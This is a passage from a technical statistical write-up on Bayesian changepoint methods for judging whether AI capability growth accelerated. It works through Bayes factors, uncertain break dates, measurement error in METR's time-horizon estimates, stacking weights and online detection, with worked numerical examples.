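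The probability of an increase, given a break, can go up even when the data make a break less likely. If the estimated rise had been 3 points a year instead of 7, with the same standard error, the Bayes factor would be 0.74. The probability of a break would fall from 50 to 43 percent, while the probability of an increase, given a break, would go up from 50 to 80 percent.

The no-break model is a good approximation to the claim that any change in the growth rate was too small to matter. If the model allows small changes, with a standard deviation of half a point a year, instead of fixing the change at zero, the Bayes factor in the example drops only from 3.8 to 3.6. This answers a serious argument for using the second number, which is that the growth rate of AI capabilities has surely never been exactly constant, so the no-break model is false and the only question is whether the change was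 up or down. Someone who doubts that the sign of δ is interesting can also calculate the probability of a change large enough to matter. The probability of a rise of more than 2 points a year is 0.70, allowing for the possibility that there was no break.

### When the date is unknown

An analyst rarely knows the date of a break in advance. Suppose there are five possible dates, all equally likely if a break occurred, and the example used the third, C. Moving the break changes which scores count as early and which as late, so each date has its own estimate, standard error and Bayes factor.

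| Date of break | Estimated rise in slope | Standard error | Bayes factor against no break | Probability of this date, given a break | Posterior probability, at even prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 9% | 6% |
| B | 5.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 17% | 11% |
| C | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 42% | 27% |
| D | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 22% | 14% |
| E | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 10% | 6% |
| No break | – | – | 1 | – | 36% |

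The Bayes factor for a break at some unknown date is the average of the five, weighted by the prior for the date. They add up to 9, so the average is 1.8, and the probability of a break is 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. An analyst who looked through the dates and picked C, with its Bayes factor of 3.8, would get 0.79 instead. That figure would be right only if the analyst had a reason to single out C before seeing the scores, such as the release of the first model trained in a new way. Such reasons are easy to find afterwards, because almost every quarter since 2023 has had some notable release.

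Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. A search for a new particle scans many possible masses, and noise will produce a large peak at one of them. *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* (Bayer and Seljak, 2020) shows that averaging over the prior corrects for this automatically, since each peak counts only in proportion to the share of the search range it occupies. In the example, C has a fifth of the prior and contributes 0.76 to the average of 1.8. Near the ends of the series, the data can hardly distinguish a break from a steady trend, so the Bayes factors are close to 1. Adding five such dates to the search would dilute the evidence further, lowering the average to 1.4.

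Epoch AI's earlier analysis of 17 frontier points instead fitted a kink by least squares at each of 5,000 candidate dates and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. It then compared this fit with a straight line using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which estimates a marginal likelihood from the best fit and a penalty for each parameter. The reported Bayes factor was 5.7. This implies that the best kink made the data nearly 100 times as probable as the best straight line did, because the penalty for two extra parameters, the date and the change of slope, divided that ratio by 17, the number of points. BIC therefore penalised the search for a date, but the penalty would have been the same for a search over six months as for one over three years. Bartoš and Wagenmakers also object that BIC corresponds to a default prior, so it can't take account of what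 an analyst already knows about the likely size of a change. Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in the date by refitting the model to resampled data, which gave a 90 percent interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

If the dates are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of each date is its Bayes factor divided by the sum of all five. In the table, C is the most probable date but has less than half the probability. Like the 0.98, these percentages assume that a break occurred. If all five Bayes factors were ten times smaller, the probability of a break would be only 15 percent, but the column of dates would be the same. Schütz and Holschneider cut an artificial series with a known break from 200 points to 25. They reported that the posterior over dates was still visibly uneven, and took this as a clear hint that a break existed. An uneven posterior helps to locate a break, but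 testing whether one occurred still requires a comparison with a steady trend.

Because the date is uncertain, the posterior for δ is now a mixture of five distributions, one for each possible date, weighted by the dates' probabilities. Its mean is 4.2 points a year, compared with 5.1 when C was known to be the date, and its standard deviation is 3.0 instead of 2.6. The probability that the growth rate rose falls from 0.98 to 0.92 given a break, and from 0.77 to 0.59 when the possibility of no break is included.

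Shimizu (2022), in *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break*, simulated series with a sudden change of level to test how ignoring uncertainty about the date of the change affects 95 percent intervals for its size. With 20 points and a true change a quarter as large as the noise, intervals that treated the best-fitting date as known contained the true value only 68 percent of the time. Bayesian intervals, which averaged over dates, contained it 96 percent of the time. When the change was twice as large as the noise, both methods reached about 95 percent because the date was easy to find. A kink should be no easier to date than a jump, since the two lines differ very little near the point where they meet.

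A model with a single break is simple to fit, because it is an ordinary regression at each candidate date and a computer can work through all the dates in turn. General-purpose sampling can be less reliable. *Stagnant*, a worked example for the Bayesian software package MultiBUGS, uses 29 measurements that Carlin and colleagues had also analysed. It first restricts the break to the positions of the data points, and the results of two runs depend entirely on where each run started. It then lets the break fall anywhere in a continuous range.

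### Estimating the noise from about ten points

The calculations so far have treated the standard error as exact, but it depends on σ, which the analyst has to estimate from the scatter of the same few points around the fitted trend. With ten points and a known break date, seven degrees of freedom remain after the regression has estimated a, b and δ. A 90 percent interval for σ then runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times its estimate.

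The Bayes factor depends heavily on where σ falls in this range. In the example with a known date, a σ at the low end would give a standard error of 2.1 and a Bayes factor of 43. A σ at the high end would give a standard error of 5.4 and a Bayes factor of 1.1, which is practically no evidence.

A full Bayesian analysis averages over σ as well as the other unknowns. This replaces the normal curve for the estimate with a Student-t curve, which has a similar peak but thicker tails. An estimate of 7 is then less surprising under a steady trend, because the scatter may be larger than it looks. With flat priors for a and b, a prior proportional to 1/σ and the same prior for δ, the Bayes factor falls from 3.8 to 2.6 and the probability of a break from 0.79 to 0.72. The probability of an increase, given a break, falls from 0.98 to about 0.95. Bartoš and Wagenmakers warn that their formula, which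 assumes a normal curve, becomes less accurate in small samples, and they mention a Student-t curve as one possible replacement.

Searching for the best date makes the problem worse. The date with the smallest squared errors also gives the smallest estimate of σ, so an analyst who selects it will tend to understate the noise and overstate z. Estimating σ separately at each date and then averaging avoids relying on the smallest estimate.

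The prior for σ² also matters more with ten points than with several hundred. An inverse-gamma prior that favours values near the true variance brings the Bayes factor back towards 3.8, while one that favours values that are too small can make ordinary scatter look like proof of a break. It is safest to base the prior on evidence from outside the ten points, such as the error bars that Epoch AI and METR publish for individual models. These give only a rough minimum for σ, because they do not include the real differences between releases.

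## Carrying measurement error into the trend

Each frontier point is an estimate from an earlier statistical fit, and the errors in different AI models' estimates are correlated. The regressions so far have instead treated each point as a direct reading with independent noise. An analyst can deal with this using either a two-stage analysis or a joint model. A two-stage analysis first estimates each AI model's capability and then fits a trend through the estimates. A joint model estimates the tasks' difficulty, the AI models' abilities and the trend together from the raw results. METR's time horizon is a good case for comparing the two, because METR works in two stages and others have refitted its data jointly.

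### METR's two stages

In the first stage, METR fits a logistic curve separately to each AI model's passes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the AI model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the logarithms are base 2 and β is 0.6. An AI model with a two-hour horizon then has an 80 percent chance of success on a task of about 24 minutes, 65 percent on a one-hour task, and 23 percent on an eight-hour task.

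The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The second stage is a straight line:

log h = intercept + growth rate × release date + error

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses this method and reports a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240. The interval comes from resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task 10,000 times. The trend line gives a poorly measured AI model as much weight as a well-measured one, although the paper reports that weighting the points differently hardly changed the slope.

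Fitting in two stages has advantages. Each horizon depends only on that AI model's results and the human times, so adding a new release doesn't change the old estimates. The first stage also ignores release dates, so Nguyen and Fithian, who re-estimated METR's horizons, regard the exponential growth in its plot as an empirical finding. But fitting in two stages loses some information, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledged when they suggested that future work fit everything at once.

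### Errors that AI models share

All the AI models attempt the same tasks, so if the suite's one-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every estimated horizon near an hour will be too long. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon.

Suppose the estimates for two AI models each have a 95 percent interval that extends a factor of two either way, which is a standard error of about half a doubling. The growth between them would have a standard error of 0.7 doublings if their errors were independent, but only 0.3 if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. In the correlated case, someone who treated the published intervals as independent would make the growth look more than twice as uncertain as it is.

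Shared errors can also create a false break if they affect only part of the scale. Suppose the true horizon doubles every six months, and the recorded task lengths are correct up to one hour. Above that, each doubling in true length is recorded as 1.25 doublings, so a four-hour task is recorded as 5.7 hours. When the horizon passes one hour, measured growth rises from 2 to 2.5 doublings a year, although true growth hasn't changed. The error can't be detected from the scatter, because the later points all share it and lie as close to the new line as the earlier points did to the old one.

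METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the limits of the time horizon that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, not recorded times, and that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

A two-stage analysis can allow for some of this by giving the second stage the covariances of the first-stage errors. The spread of the scores around the trend is then

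S + σ²I

where S is a matrix of the measurement variances and covariances, I is the identity matrix, and σ now covers only the real differences between releases. A bootstrap can supply S if each round uses the same redrawn tasks for every AI model. METR's intervals for individual horizons come from a separate bootstrap for each AI model, so they can't supply it. The draws behind the Bayesian ECI can, because each draw contains a capability for every AI model.

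Fitting a line to each draw and pooling the slopes counts the measurement noise twice, because the estimates already scatter around the true capabilities and the draws scatter around the estimates. The points then look noisier than they are, which can hide a real break.

### How sensitive the horizons are

Resampling tasks does not correct a wrong task length or a badly shaped curve. Alexander Barry examined both problems in a March 2026 note for METR. The suite then had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. Barry considered this choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction. The intervals were wider still at the top of the range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, with a 95 percent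 interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The alternatives that Barry tried mostly lowered this estimate, though they stayed within the interval.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 h |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| The same β for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correcting for noise in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
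| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |

The second row is odd, because better results on short tasks gave a shorter horizon. This happens because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and for a model that does well on short tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Suppose an AI model succeeds on 85 percent of one-hour tasks. The curve crosses 50 percent at 7.4 hours if β is 0.6, but at 11.1 hours if β is 0.5. For a weak model that succeeds on 15 percent of one-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers the horizon from 8.1 minutes to 5.4. The measured growth between the two models, counted in doublings, therefore increases by a fifth.

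METR made a mistake of this kind until 3 March 2026. Its software included a regularization term that penalized large values of β, which made all the curves too flat. Removing the term lowered recent AI models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed earlier models' horizons less. Barry also tested how well each kind of curve predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The version with a single β for all AI models did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

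Noise in the task lengths is harder to correct. Barry estimated that 80 percent of individual human timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. To estimate the effect of this noise, Barry added more to the lengths, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this gave the 36 percent reduction in the table. The extrapolation is fragile because when Barry added about as much noise as the data probably already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to a 150 percent increase.

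The correction barely changed the estimated horizons of AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it lowers only the end of the series, where analysts look for acceleration. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 36 percent cut equals about two and a half months of progress. Even the direction of the total error is uncertain. Barry expected most of the longest tasks to be shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Kwa and colleagues had expected long tasks to be longer than recorded, because people often failed them and only successful attempts were averaged. The extrapolation corrects for random noise but not for the bias from excluding failed attempts.

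### Moss's joint model

In February 2026, Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, combined the two stages in one Bayesian model:

log-odds of success = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)

difficulty = constant + rate × log(human time) + task deviation

ability = trend at the release date + deviation of that AI model

Discrimination is how sharply a task separates strong AI models from weak ones, and it differs by task. The task deviation allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and they differed a lot. A ten-minute task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute task. The last deviation allows AI models released on the same day to differ in ability. Uncertainty about the tasks now passes into the trend automatically, including the uncertainty that all AI models share.

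Nguyen and Fithian later found another dependence that METR's curve ignores, between an AI model's repeated attempts at the same task. If those attempts were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks.

Joint fitting can obscure a break in the trend because it pulls uncertain ability estimates towards the assumed trend. An AI model near the top of the task suite has few informative failures, so a straight-line trend will make it look less exceptional than a curved trend will. An analyst looking for a break therefore has to compare complete fits with different trends. Checking for a bend in the abilities estimated from a straight-line fit would understate any acceleration.

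Moss fitted four trends to METR's expanded suite, with GPT-5.2 as the latest release: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts for when the horizon would reach one month or 125 years of human work.

| Trend in ability | One month: mean forecast | 95% interval | 125 years: mean forecast | 95% interval |
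|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |

The S-curve almost never reached either length. With the straight line, the doubling time was 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1). Each interval assumes that its trend is right, so none accounts for the differences between rows. Moss also tried a trend that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the results contained almost no information about it.

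The intervals are also too narrow because, as Moss pointed out, the model treats the human times as exact. One remedy is to treat each task's true time as unknown and the recorded time as a noisy measurement of it. *Bayesian measurement error model*, part of the manual for Stan, the software Moss used, describes this approach. In comments on the post, Barry added that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had human timings. Moss used a single spread for all tasks, so errors in the guessed times counted as variation in difficulty. Barry's own Bayesian model separated tasks with human timings from those with guessed times. Its 80 percent horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's, while Moss's were roughly a tenth of METR's. The difference between these estimates matters a great deal for what AI models can do reliably, but much less for the growth rate, because it mostly shifts the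 whole series up or down.

Moss's straight-line link between difficulty and log human time may also be a weakness, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. The effect on the trend may be small. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, which allow for the flat stretch, almost coincide with METR's log horizons after rescaling (R² = 0.996). Each ability estimate depends on results across the whole suite, so one unusual region has limited influence. There could still be a modest bend, even with an R² that high.

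### Leave-one-out scores

Moss compared the trends by their leave-one-out predictive scores. The analyst removes one result, fits the model to the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability that the fit gives to the missing result. The score is the sum over all the results:

score = Σ log p(result i | all other results)

Thousands of refits would take too long, so software approximates them by reweighting the draws from a single fit. A result never contributes to its own prediction, so a more flexible model gets no automatic advantage. The four trends' scores differed by at most about 6 points. A gap of this size can easily arise by chance, even though it corresponds to a factor of 400 in probability, because it is the sum of thousands of small differences that partly cancel.

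If the missing item is a single task result, the score is also a weak test of the trend, because the AI model's results on the other tasks already show how able it is. Suppose those results determine its ability to within half a doubling, the scatter around the trend is also half a doubling, and two trends differ by 0.3 doublings at the model's release date. The two fits then give ability estimates that differ by only 0.15 doublings. With a β of 0.6, that changes the predicted chance of success by at most about 2 percentage points. Even if one trend were exactly right, its score would gain only about 0.001 points per result on the other's, so it would need around a thousand results to lead by one point. An analyst should therefore expect nearly equal scores whether or not growth has accelerated.

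### A broken trend and its stacking weight

Moss noticed a kink in the trend when earlier AI models were included, but did not fit one because the computation would have taken too long. Later in 2026, Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, fitted a kink in a version that also treated the human times as uncertain. Korenblit first compared three distributions for the errors in those times. A heavy-tailed Student-t scored best at −1,097.5, followed by a lognormal at −1,164.9 and a Weibull at −1,219.3. The 67-point gap between the first two is strong evidence that human timings contain more extreme values than a lognormal allows.

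The evidence about the trend was much weaker. A trend with a break in early 2024 got 64 percent of the stacking weight against a straight line, but Korenblit described the two fits as almost equally good and the result as a lean toward the break. The slope after the break was 3.14, almost eight times the 0.41 before it. By comparison, the doubling times of 207 days from Kwa and colleagues and 4.3 months from Moss differ by a factor of only 1.6. The low early slope may reflect a shortage of early data, since only two of the 20 AI models in Barry's March note, both versions of GPT-4, came out before 2024.

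These analyses describe the record as of early 2026. By May, METR had added Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues used new and much longer tasks.

Stacking is a method for combining forecasts. It finds the mixture of models that would have predicted the left-out results best, by choosing weights w that add up to 1 and maximize

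Σ log(w₁ × p₁(result i) + w₂ × p₂(result i))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' leave-one-out probabilities. The weight of 64 percent therefore describes the best mixture. It is not a 64 percent probability that a break occurred, and the two numbers can differ greatly in either direction.

Suppose model A gives a probability of 0.8 to 55 of 100 results and 0.4 to the other 45, and model B does the reverse. The best mixture gives A a weight of only 65 percent, because B predicts 45 of the results better. If the predictions had been fixed in advance, the Bayes factor for A would be 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and with even prior odds A's posterior probability would be 99.9 percent. With ten times as many results in the same proportions, the weight would still be 65 percent, but the Bayes factor would be 2¹⁰⁰.

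Now suppose A gives each of 100 results a probability of 0.501 and B gives each 0.500. A is always slightly better, so stacking gives it all the weight. But the Bayes factor is only 1.2, which raises the probability of A from 50 percent to 55 percent.

Stacking also ignores how plausible a break was beforehand. Two analysts who gave a break prior probabilities of 5 percent and 50 percent would both get Korenblit's 64. Calculating the probability of a break would require priors and marginal likelihoods for both versions. For a better predictive test, the analyst could leave out all of an AI model's results at once, so that the trend has to predict that model's ability without its other scores. But there would be only a couple of dozen AI models to predict, and few of them came out before the supposed break.

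## Allowing several breaks and updating with each new model

The one-break model takes all the scores at once and compares a steady trend with a single change. But AI progress may have changed pace more than once, and a new frontier point arrives every couple of months. Bayesian online changepoint detection allows any number of breaks and revises the probabilities after each release. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, and Fearnhead and Liu (2007), in *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems*, worked out the calculation independently.

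### The run length

The run length is the number of data points since the last break. It is three if the trend last changed just before the three latest frontier points, and zero if the trend has changed since the latest point. Nobody can observe the run length directly, so the method keeps a probability for every possible value.

An update combines these probabilities with two other quantities. One is the break rate H, the chance that the trend changes before the next point. The other is the predictive probability π(r), the density that the new score has under a trend fitted to the last r points. For r = 0 there are no such points, and π comes from the prior alone. Write P(r) for the joint probability of run length r and all the scores so far. Then

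new P(r + 1) = old P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H)

new P(0) = Σ old P(r) × π(r) × H

The method multiplies the weight of each run by how well that run predicted the new score. A share 1 − H of the result goes to a run one point longer, and the remaining share H goes to run length zero. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. The total is also the marginal likelihood of the scores, averaged over every possible pattern of breaks, so an analyst can use it to compare priors.

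Adams and MacKay let H depend on how long the current run has lasted. A constant H means that a break is equally likely however long ago the last one was. This is the sensible choice for AI, which has too few completed runs to support anything more elaborate. They tried the method on 4,050 measurements from a borehole, three years of daily stock returns and 111 years of coal-mining disasters. For the first two series they assumed an average of one break per 250 data points, an interval more than ten times as long as the AI frontier record.

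With a constant break rate, the probability of run length zero equals that rate after every update, whatever the scores are. This is because the second formula sets new P(0) to H times the sum of all the weighted runs, and the method then divides by that same sum. A break at run length zero comes after the latest score, so there is no data yet to test it. An alarm set to go off when this probability rises would therefore never go off. The useful number is the probability that the run is short, for example that the trend changed within the last three releases.

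This property depends on when a method starts counting a segment. In *Efficient Bayesian Analysis of Multiple Changepoint Models with Dependence across Segments*, Fearnhead and Liu (2009) count a segment only once it has a data point, and they judge that point by the new segment's prediction, so their probability for the newest segment depends on the data.

### Two updates

Suppose the break rate is 0.1 and the next two frontier points both score well above the old trend, which gives each of them a density of 0.02. A segment that began just before the first of them gives that point a density of 0.10. Having learned from it, the segment gives the second point 0.12. Leaving aside any later break, the probability of this one after the first point is

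0.1 × 0.10 / (0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.36

and after the second it is

0.36 × 0.12 / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.02) = 0.77

| | Break rate 0.10 | Break rate 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Before either point | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| After the first point | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| After the second point | 0.77 | 0.38 |

Under either break rate, the first point multiplies the odds of a break by 5 and the second by 6, for a combined factor of 30. The columns differ only because the starting odds are 1 to 9 in one and 1 to 49 in the other.

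The full recursion also allows for a second break between the two points. Assume a break rate of 0.1 and that a segment starting there gives the second point a density of 0.10. The probability is then 0.64 that the last break came before the first point, 0.17 that it came between the points, and 0.19 that there was no recent break. The probability that the trend changed recently is now 0.81, but the date of the change is less certain.

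A single surprising release can also turn out to be a fluke. If the second point had fallen back towards the old trend, with a density of 0.10 under that trend and 0.03 under the new segment, the probability of a new segment in the simpler calculation would have dropped from 0.36 to 0.14.

### Learning a new slope from a few releases

Adams and MacKay assume that each segment's parameters are drawn independently from the same prior. This assumption suits rock layers better than a capability index. The record on the ECI rose from about 125 to 174 in under four years, so the prior for any segment's level has to cover at least that range. A prior with a standard deviation of 20 points gives the first score of a new segment a density of at most 0.02. The old trend, with noise of 2 points, gives a score near its forecast a density of about 0.2. A break therefore starts at a tenfold disadvantage,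 even though the next leading AI model will obviously score somewhere near the last one.

Learning the slope takes even longer. The table assumes noise of 2 points and a release every two months, starting two months after the break. The joined line starts where the old trend ended, and for simplicity the old trend and the date of the break are known exactly. The last column gives the Bayes factor for a kink that raises growth by 7 points a year, if the scores fall exactly on the new line and the prior for the change has a standard deviation of 5.

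| New points | Months since the break | Standard error of new slope, independent line | Standard error of new slope, joined line | Bayes factor for the kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 12.0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 4 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.4 | 2.2 | 29 |

After two releases, an independent line has a standard error of 17 points a year, more than twice the 7-point rise it is meant to detect. The joined line does much better, but the first release still counts slightly against a break, because the kink has moved the score by only 1.2 points, less than the noise. The evidence for a break is still weak at six months but strong at eight, because the gap between the old and new lines keeps growing. In practice the wait would be longer, because the old trend and the date of the break are both uncertain.

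A simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling of capability growth sooner, about three months after it began. The simulation used artificial benchmark scores and fitted a line with one break, mainly to frontier models. Detection was 27 percent faster when all the AI models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. Three months seems optimistic for the real frontier record, which would gain only one or two data points by then. Under the table's assumptions, a doubling from 10 to 20 points a year gives a Bayes factor of only 1.6 after four months, though it reaches 17 after six.

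### Segments that join

Requiring segments to join makes the calculation harder. If segments are independent, everything before the last break is irrelevant to the current segment. If they join, the current segment's starting level depends on the previous segment's slope, which depends on when that segment began, and so on back to the start of the series, so the number of histories to track grows exponentially.

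In their 2009 paper, Fearnhead and Liu deal with this by replacing the mixture of all these histories at each possible break with a single distribution that has the same averages and spread. They fitted curves to 300 simulated series of 256 to 1,024 points and found that this approximation made a negligible difference. Their formulas use the actual position of each point, so the points can be unevenly spaced.

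Their model also lets each break be either a jump or a continuous change, with equal prior probability. On the borehole data, a version that allowed only jumps found about 30 jumps, nearly twice as many as the version that allowed both. The authors thought the jumps-only version was overfitting, and three of the extra jumps looked spurious to them. An analyst who allowed only jumps in a capability index could likewise mistake one change of slope for several sudden advances.

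The AI record is short enough that the approximation is unnecessary. Eighteen frontier points have 17 gaps between them. With at most three breaks, each either a kink or a jump at a set date within its gap, there are about 6,000 possible patterns. Each pattern is an ordinary regression, so a computer can fit all of them and average the results. It can also try several dates within the longer gaps.

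The prior for the new slope matters more. Fearnhead and Liu centre it on zero, which for AI would mean expecting progress to stop at every break. Centring it on the old slope is more reasonable, and the one-break model does this by centring the change on zero. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (2004), which deals with US Treasury bill rates, also uses the size and duration of past breaks to predict future ones. This is a good idea for a series with many breaks, but the AI record may contain one or two, so the forecast would depend almost entirely on the prior.

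### Irregular releases

The recursion applies the break rate once per data point, so it gives every gap between releases the same chance of containing a break. This makes little sense when releases are unevenly spaced. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 31 March 2025 and o3 16 days later, whereas nearly a year passed between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

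The remedy is to set the break rate per year and convert it for each gap:

chance of a break in the gap = 1 − e^(−rate × length of gap in years)

At 0.6 breaks a year, the chance of a break is 10 percent for a typical two-month gap, 2.6 percent for the 16 days before o3 and 44 percent for the gap after GPT-4. A yearly rate also keeps the expected number of breaks a year from depending on how often developers release models. With a rate per release, splitting the same progress into twice as many releases would double that number.

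A long gap without a new record suggests slow growth, but the recursion doesn't use this information because it updates only when a frontier point arrives. It also forecasts each score as though it could fall anywhere around the trend, although a frontier point must by definition beat the previous record. This second problem matters most for releases a few days or weeks apart, when the trend has hardly risen. An analyst can avoid both problems by modelling every serious attempt at the frontier, including those that failed to set a record, but must then decide which releases count as serious.

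### When old scores change

Online detection was designed for measurements that stay fixed once recorded, but each refit of the ECI can change old scores. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, even the scores of models with no new results can change. The run-length probabilities carried over from the previous release would then be based on outdated scores.

Revisions to the index can look like acceleration. GPT-6 Astra held the record in September 2026 with 166. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 just after the switch to the Bayesian index, and Bogaart and colleagues described that score as higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. An analyst who added 174 to the September series would see a gain of 8 points in about two months, more than three times the pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI had found for reasoning models. Some of that gain could come from the new method.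 To find out, the analyst has to compare both models' scores from the same version of the index.

It is therefore best to rerun the recursion from the first frontier point whenever the index changes, which takes almost no time with eighteen points. The analyst should also keep each old version of the scores, both to tell whether a new release or a revision raised the probability of a break and to check later what the method would have concluded at the time. The newest points need the most caution, because each may be based on only four benchmark results and the probability of a recent break depends mostly on these points.

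### Finding all the breaks at once

Most Bayesian methods for several breaks work offline, analysing a complete series at once. They differ mainly in how they treat the number of breaks.

Barry and Hartigan's (1993) method assumes that every position in the series has the same chance of a break, independently of the others. The software package *bcp* (Erdman and Emerson, 2007) implements the method and outputs a probability of a break at each position, which can be more informative than a list of dates. In a series of US real interest rates, a least-squares method listed a change in late 1982 alongside the others, while the Bayesian method gave it a noticeable but lower probability than the others.

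The package assumes that the series is flat between breaks, so it would fit a steadily rising index as a series of steps. Its default settings are also unsuitable for AI data. They place a uniform prior from 0 to 20 percent on the chance of a break at each position, which for eighteen points implies a 73 percent prior probability of at least one break.

*Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models* (Chib, 1998) represents the series as a sequence of numbered regimes. At each point, the series either stays in its current regime or moves to the next. The analyst fits separate versions with no breaks, one break, two breaks and so on, then compares them using Bayes factors. The method is convenient for deciding whether there were two breaks or one, and it works with complicated models within each regime.

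Fearnhead's (2006) method does not need a separate fit for each number of breaks. *Simulation-based Bayesian analysis for multiple changepoints* (Wyse and Friel, 2010) describes the calculation as running backwards from the end of the series. For each position, it finds the probability of all the later data if a new segment began there, by summing over the places where that segment could end. A forward pass then draws complete sets of breaks from the posterior. These draws are independent, whereas the samples in Chib's method are correlated and its chains can get stuck.

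This method's drawback is that it holds the break rate fixed. Wyse and Friel applied it to Tiger Woods's tournament results from 1996 to 2001 and found that the most probable number of breaks was very sensitive to the assumed rate. The same was true of the borehole data, despite its 4,050 measurements. They preferred to give the break rate its own prior and estimate it along with the breaks. For the golf results, this made two breaks the most likely number, with fairly strong support for as many as five.

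Estimating the break rate is a sensible precaution, but eighteen frontier points provide very little information about it. Even if an analyst knew that exactly one break had occurred among them, a flat prior would give a 90 percent interval for the rate of 2 to 24 percent per release. That range includes both rates in the worked example, which led to probabilities of 0.38 and 0.77.

### When online updating is worth having

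No one appears to have published an application of online Bayesian changepoint detection to an AI capability series. The closest work fits a single break offline. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared a straight line with a kinked one on the frontier points of METR's time horizon and found that the kinked line had the better BIC. When a commenter doubted that the date of the kink was robust, the author refitted the kinked line thousands of times, leaving out a random fifth of the points each time. Half of the estimated dates fell between late February and early May 2024, but the earliest 5 percent were at or before the start of 2023.

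That exercise tests whether the date depends on a few particular models. It doesn't show when an observer could first have detected the change, because the refits still include models released long afterwards. To find that out, an analyst would have to cut the series off after each release and use only the scores available by then. Another commenter suggested starting with odds such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line and multiplying them by the ratio of marginal likelihoods. Repeating that calculation after every release would approximate an online analysis with at most one break.

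An offline analysis is better for judging whether growth changed in 2024, because it can also use the releases of 2025 and 2026. Given the same scores and priors, the two approaches agree about the most recent break, and with so few points the online version saves almost no computing. The online version is useful when someone must act before the next release, such as a government that has promised to respond if progress speeds up. It also lets researchers test a method without hindsight, because each probability and forecast is recorded before the next score arrives.

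Online detection may work poorly if acceleration is smooth. Epoch AI acknowledged that its detection method assumed a single breakpoint and that real accelerations might be more continuous. If the growth rate rises a little every month, no straight segment fits for long, and the recursion will keep assigning high probability to short runs without identifying a stable break date. An analyst who sees this pattern should check whether a smooth curve fits better than a broken line before reporting a series of breaks.

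## Pooling growth rates across benchmarks and laboratories

Even when the old trend was known exactly, a single frontier series took about eight months to give strong evidence of a kink. An analyst can get more data without waiting for new releases by looking at more series. Dozens of benchmarks cover the same years, and each laboratory has its own sequence of leading models. The ECI pools benchmark scores to measure each AI model's capability. A hierarchical trend model pools growth rates instead, so it can also show whether progress sped up across all benchmarks and laboratories or only some.

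Each series j gets its own version of the one-break line:

y = aⱼ + bⱼ·t + δⱼ·max(0, t − cⱼ) + error

bⱼ ~ Normal(B, ω²)

δⱼ ~ Normal(m, τ²)

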